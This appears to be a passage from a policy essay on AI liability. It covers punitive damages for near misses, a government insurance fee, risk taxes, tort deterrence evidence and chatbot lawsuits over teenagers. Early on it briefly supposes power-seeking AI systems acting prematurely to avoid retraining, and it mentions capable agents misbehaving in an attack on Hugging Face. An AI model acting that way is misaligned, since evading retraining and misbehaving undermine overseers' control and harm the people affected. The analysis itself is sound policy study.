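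Weil replies that near misses needn't happen often, or at all, as long as developers expect them. He also expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves. A system with a short-term goal may have no reason to avoid being caught after achieving it, and one that seeks power might act too early because its developer could retrain it if it waited. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this, since people noticed very capable agents misbehaving, but we can learn little from it about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme wouldn't work for risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. For those, he would consider requiring a regulator's approval before release, as with new drugs.

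A developer might also prevent near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $10 million filter would stop four of the five expected near misses but leave the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000. If each near miss still adds $20 million in punitive damages, the filter reduces the developer's expected punitive damages by $80 million. The court can remove this advantage by adding $100 million instead of $20 million for the remaining near miss, but only if it knows that the filter suppressed the others. If the filter stops all five, the court has no case in which to charge the developer.

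Weil uses the elasticities to guard against this tactic. If a company can prevent an accident without reducing the larger risk, that accident adds little to punitive damages, so preventing it saves the company little money. This works only when the company can suppress just the less revealing accidents, and Weil admits he is worried that a company could suppress all of them.

### Can a jury estimate the odds?

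Weil argues that every policy on AI risk relies on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to make that estimate before release, whereas a jury knows how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. He adds that juries needn't be accurate in each case as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low.

But a regulator can often use a much rougher estimate. A $2 million safeguard against a $10 trillion loss is worth having if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 5 million. A regulator who thinks the reduction is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million can require the safeguard without choosing a number. A jury setting punitive damages has to choose one, and the damages at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 1,000. The regulator does need to know that the safeguard works, and Weil is right that for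 many AI risks nobody yet knows which safeguards do.

It is also unclear what an unbiased guess would be when experts disagree so widely. If one expert testifies that the chance was 1 in 1,000 and another that it was 1 in 10 million, jurors could split the difference in at least two ways. A juror who averages the two probabilities gets about 1 in 2,000, which would add $1 billion for each of five near misses. A juror who thinks in powers of ten would choose the midpoint, 1 in 100,000, and add $20 million for each, one-fiftieth as much.

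### What the Constitution allows

In Weil's clinical-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit ratios that the US Supreme Court usually accepts. They would also require a change in state law, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil wants them available even in cases of ordinary negligence or strict liability.

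The Supreme Court has sometimes taken into account harm that didn't happen. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that victim was a party to the case, and almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would not be. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams*, a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A judge might find it even harder to justify punishing a company for injuries those people never suffered.

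Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes on their own and places more hope in legislation. State legislatures can remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that companies should know what penalties they face. That seems plausible, but the harm to strangers would remain a problem.

### The state as insurer of last resort

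*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections to Weil's scheme. It would use punitive damages in an unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional way, suitable near misses may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the odds inconsistently. Trout also argues that the resulting awards would give companies such an unclear signal that they might prefer investing in good lawyers to investing in safety. He proposes that developers pay the government in advance instead.

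The US nuclear industry provides a precedent. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million, required them to carry insurance, and committed the government to covering up to $500 million in losses above that insurance. The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. If a serious accident exhausts one plant's insurance, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety, and a similar pool might do the same for AI developers.

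Trout criticises how the government charged for its protection. The fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more carefully.

In his version, developers would have to join a government programme before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. For a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, an accurate fee would be $100 million. The developer would pay it even if no near miss occurred, and no court would have to find a victim or calculate an elasticity.

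A government agency would estimate the cost of each possible disaster. To estimate the odds, it would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of the experts say a disaster has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, but the group predicted that only 20% would say so, the experts who said so earn the bonus. In theory, an expert who expects the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

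Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee, making sure that most of the experts are independent, and fining anyone who colludes. He acknowledges the method needs more testing. The method also cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, and honest experts may all be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

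The fees would help pay for safety research, which developers tend to neglect because their competitors benefit from it too. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Under the usual matching formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, but the government adds nothing if one developer gives $4 million alone.

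The programme could repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's algorithms. Two developers training equally large models would then pay the same, even if one took far more care. He also mentions setting fees individually, which seems essential if the aim is to reward safeguards.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so developers should bear the whole risk themselves or through private insurers. He thinks a liability cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. An accurate fee would answer much of this objection, because the developer would have paid for the risk above the cap. Tran questions whether public money should underwrite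 private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. Trout would reply that governments end up helping the victims of major disasters anyway, so they may as well charge for it.

Trout accepts that governments are also judgment-proof against risks to human existence, meaning they couldn't pay for the harm. For those risks, his "insurance" wouldn't compensate anybody, and the fee would be a tax on dangerous projects.

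### Taxing the risk directly

A government could charge such a tax without promising to compensate anyone, as with carbon taxes. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, thinks the approach is a poor fit for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a tax official only has to count tonnes. AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, and a tax on size would fall equally on careful and careless developers. Harm from AI is also easier to trace to one company than harm from climate change, which makes lawsuits more practical.

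These arguments are convincing for ordinary accidents but less so for catastrophes that nobody could sue over. A tax doesn't depend on a near miss, a willing plaintiff or the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages. Its main weakness is that officials must set it when they know least about the model.

To reduce the guesswork, Weil suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to insure against it. The insurer would then estimate the odds of that harm and set the premium accordingly. If no insurer offered an affordable policy, the developer couldn't release the model. This works up to the limit of what insurers will cover, around $10 billion.

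Above that limit, officials could use near misses to correct the tax. Suppose they had charged OpenAI $100 million for a model, assuming it had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If the attack on Hugging Face led them to raise that estimate to 1 in 10,000, they could charge $1 billion for the next similar model. OpenAI would then have a reason to prove that it had solved the problem before training that model. It would also have a reason to hide the next near miss, so the tax would need a heavy penalty for failing to report one.

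## Do companies change what they do when they may have to pay?

Damages, penalties and taxes can prevent harm only if companies respond to them. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors, drivers and manufacturers, usually by comparing accidents before and after a change in the law. The results are mixed. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), a review of earlier reviews, finds clear support for deterrence in only one area, the liability of company directors to their shareholders. Companies whose directors had insurance against such claims were more likely to overpay for other firms and to have to correct their published earnings. Even there, the insurance may not be the cause, because directors who plan to take risks may buy more of it. Six studies of car accidents linked no-fault insurance, which reduces what careless drivers owe, to 2–15% more fatal accidents, while five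 others found no effect.

### Patient safety after damages caps

Some of the best evidence that liability makes people more careful comes from hospitals. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses. Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The deterrent effect of tort law* that such caps were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals.

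In an earlier version of the study, which Nora Freeman Engstrom describes in Jotwell, Zabinski and Black compared the five states with 26 others that adopted no cap in those years. They used hospital billing records to count injuries that good care can usually prevent, such as those from an instrument left inside a patient. These injuries rose by 10–15% in the states with caps. Deaths did not noticeably increase, and care got worse only gradually, which may be why earlier researchers who counted deaths soon after a reform often found no effect.

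An effect this large is surprising, because doctors personally pay for very little of the harm they cause. Few patients injured by negligence sue, and Engstrom notes that a doctor's insurance premium rarely depends on that doctor's record. Billing records also miss many injuries, and something else may have changed in the five states at the same time.

Other researchers found smaller effects. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena used hospital and survey data from 1979 to 2008 and concluded that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that six of eight earlier studies of the same kind of cap found no effect on patients. Liability probably makes hospitals somewhat safer, but it is unlikely to prevent most injuries.

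### States without punitive damages

In the 1990s, Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington generally did not allow punitive damages. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, found that these states did not have more accidents than the rest of the country. They should have had more if the threat of punitive damages makes companies more careful.

| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Other states |
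|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Industrial sites that reduced toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Deaths from medical accidents per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Viscusi still found no deterrent effect after adjusting for factors such as income and the mix of industries. He concluded that punitive damages are too unpredictable to influence companies and that they should no longer apply to corporate safety and environmental cases. Exxon partly funded this research and much of the work with mock jurors.

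Theodore Eisenberg objected that 50 states might be too few to reveal an effect. He also argued that federal environmental law was already so strict that punitive damages could add little. Viscusi (1998), in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, replied that each state's figure combines the records of many companies, often over several years. He added that if regulation leaves punitive damages nothing to do, getting rid of them would do no harm.

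Eisenberg's statistical objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Combining many companies makes each state's figure more accurate, but it doesn't remove other differences between states, as Viscusi acknowledged. Viscusi's published test statistics also imply wide margins of error. The 95% confidence intervals include the possibility that punitive damages cut the rate of deaths from medical accidents by about 30% and the rate of all accidental deaths by about 10%. The comparison could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one Zabinski and Black found in hospitals.

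Luban's *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages* (1998) rejected the idea that only deterrence can justify these awards. It also suggested that the four states might benefit from punitive damages elsewhere, because a national company may follow the same safety policy everywhere. Viscusi answered that he had deliberately chosen local risks such as chemical spills, and that differences between states' workers' compensation laws do affect job safety. His answer is reasonable for chemical plants, but a chatbot is usually the same product in every state. If Nebraska bans punitive damages and Florida allows them, OpenAI has little reason to make ChatGPT less safe in Nebraska. A similar comparison for AI would therefore probably find no difference between states, even if punitive damages deterred companies.

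A later study suggests that some liability may even increase accidental deaths. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) studied accidental deaths, excluding those from car accidents, in American states from 1981 to 2000 as legislatures restricted lawsuits. Four kinds of reform, including caps on damages for non-financial losses and a higher standard of evidence for punitive damages, were associated with fewer deaths. Reforms that let courts take account of a victim's own insurance were associated with more. Overall, they associate the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

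One suggested explanation for the drop in deaths in states that restricted lawsuits is that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper and easier to find. Another is that people take more care when they expect less compensation. The data can't show which is right. The total drop is also hard to explain, because falls caused 22% of the deaths in this category and medical care only 6%, and it isn't obvious how a stricter standard of evidence for punitive damages would prevent many falls. These states may have become safer for other reasons.

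### Does the form of payment matter?

We can learn little from this research about which remedy deters best. Zabinski and Black studied limits on one part of compensation, Viscusi studied punitive damages, and Rubin and Shepherd compared several legal reforms. None of them isolated the effect of disgorgement, which takes a company's profit, so the case for it still rests mainly on theory.

Researchers have more often studied caps on punitive damages in medicine. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe seven such studies, most of which found no change in patient care. But if Eisenberg was right that punitive damages play no major role in malpractice cases, capping them would barely change the damages doctors face, and doctors would have no reason to behave differently.

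Eisenberg and Christoph Engel later tested in a laboratory how the size and likelihood of damages affect cooperation. Students played a game in which each could cooperate for the good of the group or gain at the others' expense, and players who lost out could sometimes claim damages. When damages only equalled the loss, cooperation still declined over time. According to van Rooij and Brownlee, damages improved cooperation only when they were likely enough or when the researchers tripled them. The 1/p rule predicts roughly this result, although students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for a company deciding whether to delay a product.

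Research on crime suggests that the two solutions may not work equally well. Criminologists have found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and some estimate that punishment starts to deter only when its likelihood reaches 25–40%. Under the 1/p rule, a company that pays $1 million for one injury in ten has the same incentive as a company that pays $100,000 for every injury. If managers respond to punishment more as offenders do, the second company will be more careful. Detailed logs and compulsory incident reports would then deter better than a large multiplier. The difference may be smaller for companies than for individual offenders, because companies have lawyers and insurers to calculate small risks.

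### Suppliers who stopped selling

Liability can also stop companies from selling useful things. In the 1980s DuPont and other large chemical companies supplied the plastics for many medical implants, though these sales were a tiny part of their business. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients who had received them sued DuPont instead. Makers of breast implants had similar problems. Suppliers became afraid of the whole implant business and began to withdraw from it.

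To measure the effect on new technology, Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, since demand for those might have fallen anyway. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This supports the view that the fall was due to the shortage of materials, and not just to a general loss of confidence in implants.

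The chemical companies' own patenting did not fall, because they had plenty of other customers. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty products. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

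They suggest the same could happen in AI, where large suppliers also serve many small companies. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year by licensing its model to health startups, but expects to pay $3 million a year in claims that the startups can't pay themselves. The developer will stop licensing the model to them, even if the startups' patients gain far more than $3 million. Joint and several liability makes this more likely.

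Copying the 1998 law for AI would be a mistake, though. DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic, and Vitek decided how to use it in jaw implants. An AI developer's training decisions can determine whether a startup's AI health adviser recognises an infection, and the startup may be unable to correct them. A law could reasonably exempt the developer from claims over the startup's mistakes, but not from claims over flaws in the model.

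### Fewer new products, but safer ones

The implant crisis was an extreme case. Galasso and Luo mention two broader studies that found the opposite. In the 1980s, American companies that paid more for liability insurance also tended to spend more on research. Later, medical device patents declined in states that reduced doctors' liability. Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to invest in making their products safer and doctors to pay more for safer equipment.

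*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied how lawsuits affected 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a major group of lawsuits was under way, about seven years on average, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also cut back, but by less. The companies did not cut back in other categories or file fewer patents, and new products returned soon after the lawsuits ended.

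The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than the earlier ones. It is unclear whether patients benefited overall. A safer heart valve prevents injuries, but if it arrived seven years late, a patient who needed it may have died waiting, and court records don't include such deaths.

Some of the delay may be due to the rules of evidence. A company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit risks showing the jury that the original could have been safer. States differ on whether plaintiffs can use the redesign as evidence, but lawyers advise companies to think carefully before making changes. If judges want an AI developer to correct a dangerous model quickly, they should not let plaintiffs use the correction to prove that the old version was defective.

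Galasso and Luo also found that public information about injuries and malfunctions significantly affects the chance of a lawsuit. They used a database of reported problems with about 100 types of device, which the US Food and Drug Administration kept unpublished for two decades. A public register of AI incidents could similarly raise the tracing rate.

### Warnings for everyone

Liability can also make a company too cautious with each customer. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may order tests that patients don't need, which is known as defensive medicine. One review that van Rooij and Brownlee discuss linked caps on non-financial damages to less defensive medicine, more doctors and lower health spending, while another found more mixed results.

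An AI company can practise defensive medicine at almost no cost to itself. Suppose the health adviser starts telling every user with a headache to see a doctor, and 100,000 healthy people a year each make a $150 visit. They and their insurers pay the $15 million bill, which is more than the $10 million of harm the missing safeguard caused. The company pays none of that bill, so it would probably rather change one line of instructions than spend $2 million on a safeguard that can tell which headaches are dangerous.

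Warnings also lose their value when there are too many. A user who has seen "consult a doctor" under 50 harmless answers is likely to ignore it under the one that matters. Courts could discourage overuse by asking whether a warning helped users recognise the danger, not only whether there was one. A company that refers everybody to a doctor should not automatically escape liability when it misses an obvious emergency.

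### Chatbots and teenagers

Nobody has yet measured how liability affects AI companies the way researchers have for hospitals. The clearest examples so far concern teenagers. Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their chatbots soon after families sued them, but other pressure was building at the same time.

| Date | Company | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Megan Garcia sues over her son's suicide | Promises less suggestive content for minors and a notice after an hour of use |
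| December 2024 | Character.AI | Two Texas families sue, and the state opens an investigation | Announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue over his suicide | Promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | The FTC opens an inquiry into chatbots, and the Senate holds a hearing | Launches parental controls |
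| October 2025 | Character.AI | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |

OpenAI launched its controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued. The lawsuit probably affected the timing. No court had ordered either company to pay anything, but that is consistent with deterrence, because a company that expects to lose has a reason to act before the verdict.

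But OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks about three weeks before the lawsuit, so it was already doing some work on the problem. Character.AI's most drastic change took effect in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, and the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It also had less to lose than one might expect, since its chief executive said that fewer than a tenth of its users reported being under 18.

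Publicity can change what a company does. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation, and about two weeks after the report Meta said it would train the chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. These changes did not follow a lawsuit over the chatbots, although Meta was already defending many cases about teenagers on its social networks.

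The effects of publicity and liability are also hard to separate because lawsuits produce news. The Raines' complaint quoted their son's conversations with ChatGPT, and journalists around the world repeated them. If OpenAI was responding mainly to the coverage, a small claim with shocking evidence might change a product more than a large claim that nobody reads about. That would disadvantage people whose injuries attract little coverage, such as thousands of users who each lose $500 to a chatbot's tax advice.

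A new feature doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can later disconnect them, though OpenAI notifies the parent. To judge whether the lawsuits prevented harm, researchers would need to know how many families use the controls and whether fewer teenagers are harmed.

### Years between harm and payment

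A lawsuit may affect a company within weeks, but the company usually pays much later. Olson (2026) observes in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that a product can transform the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards are adequate. New Mexico's penalty against Meta came more than eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became major news, and the appeal could take several more years.

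Delay weakens deterrence because companies value money now more than money later. A startup that could earn 20% a year on its cash would value a $5 million payment due in eight years at about $1.2 million today. Suppose victims of the health adviser trace half their injuries to it. If the company had to pay them at once, it would expect to lose $5 million, so it would install the $2 million safeguard. If it expected to pay eight years later, it would leave the safeguard out, because installing it would cost more than the $1.2 million at which the company values the delayed payment.

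Courts can correct for this by adding interest from the date of the injury. To restore the full incentive, the interest would have to match what the company could earn on the money. At 20% a year, the $5 million would grow to about $21.5 million after eight years. Most courts use much lower rates, and Rubin and Shepherd report that some states have limited such interest further. Legislators argued that it overcompensates victims and punishes defendants for delays they didn't cause. But the company could use the money during the delay, whoever caused it.

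Interest doesn't help if the people who made the decision have left. A manager who earns a bonus for launching early may be working elsewhere when the company pays. AI companies also replace their products unusually quickly. Two years after GPT-4o's launch, Florida alleged in court that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests. By then, OpenAI had already removed the model from ChatGPT.
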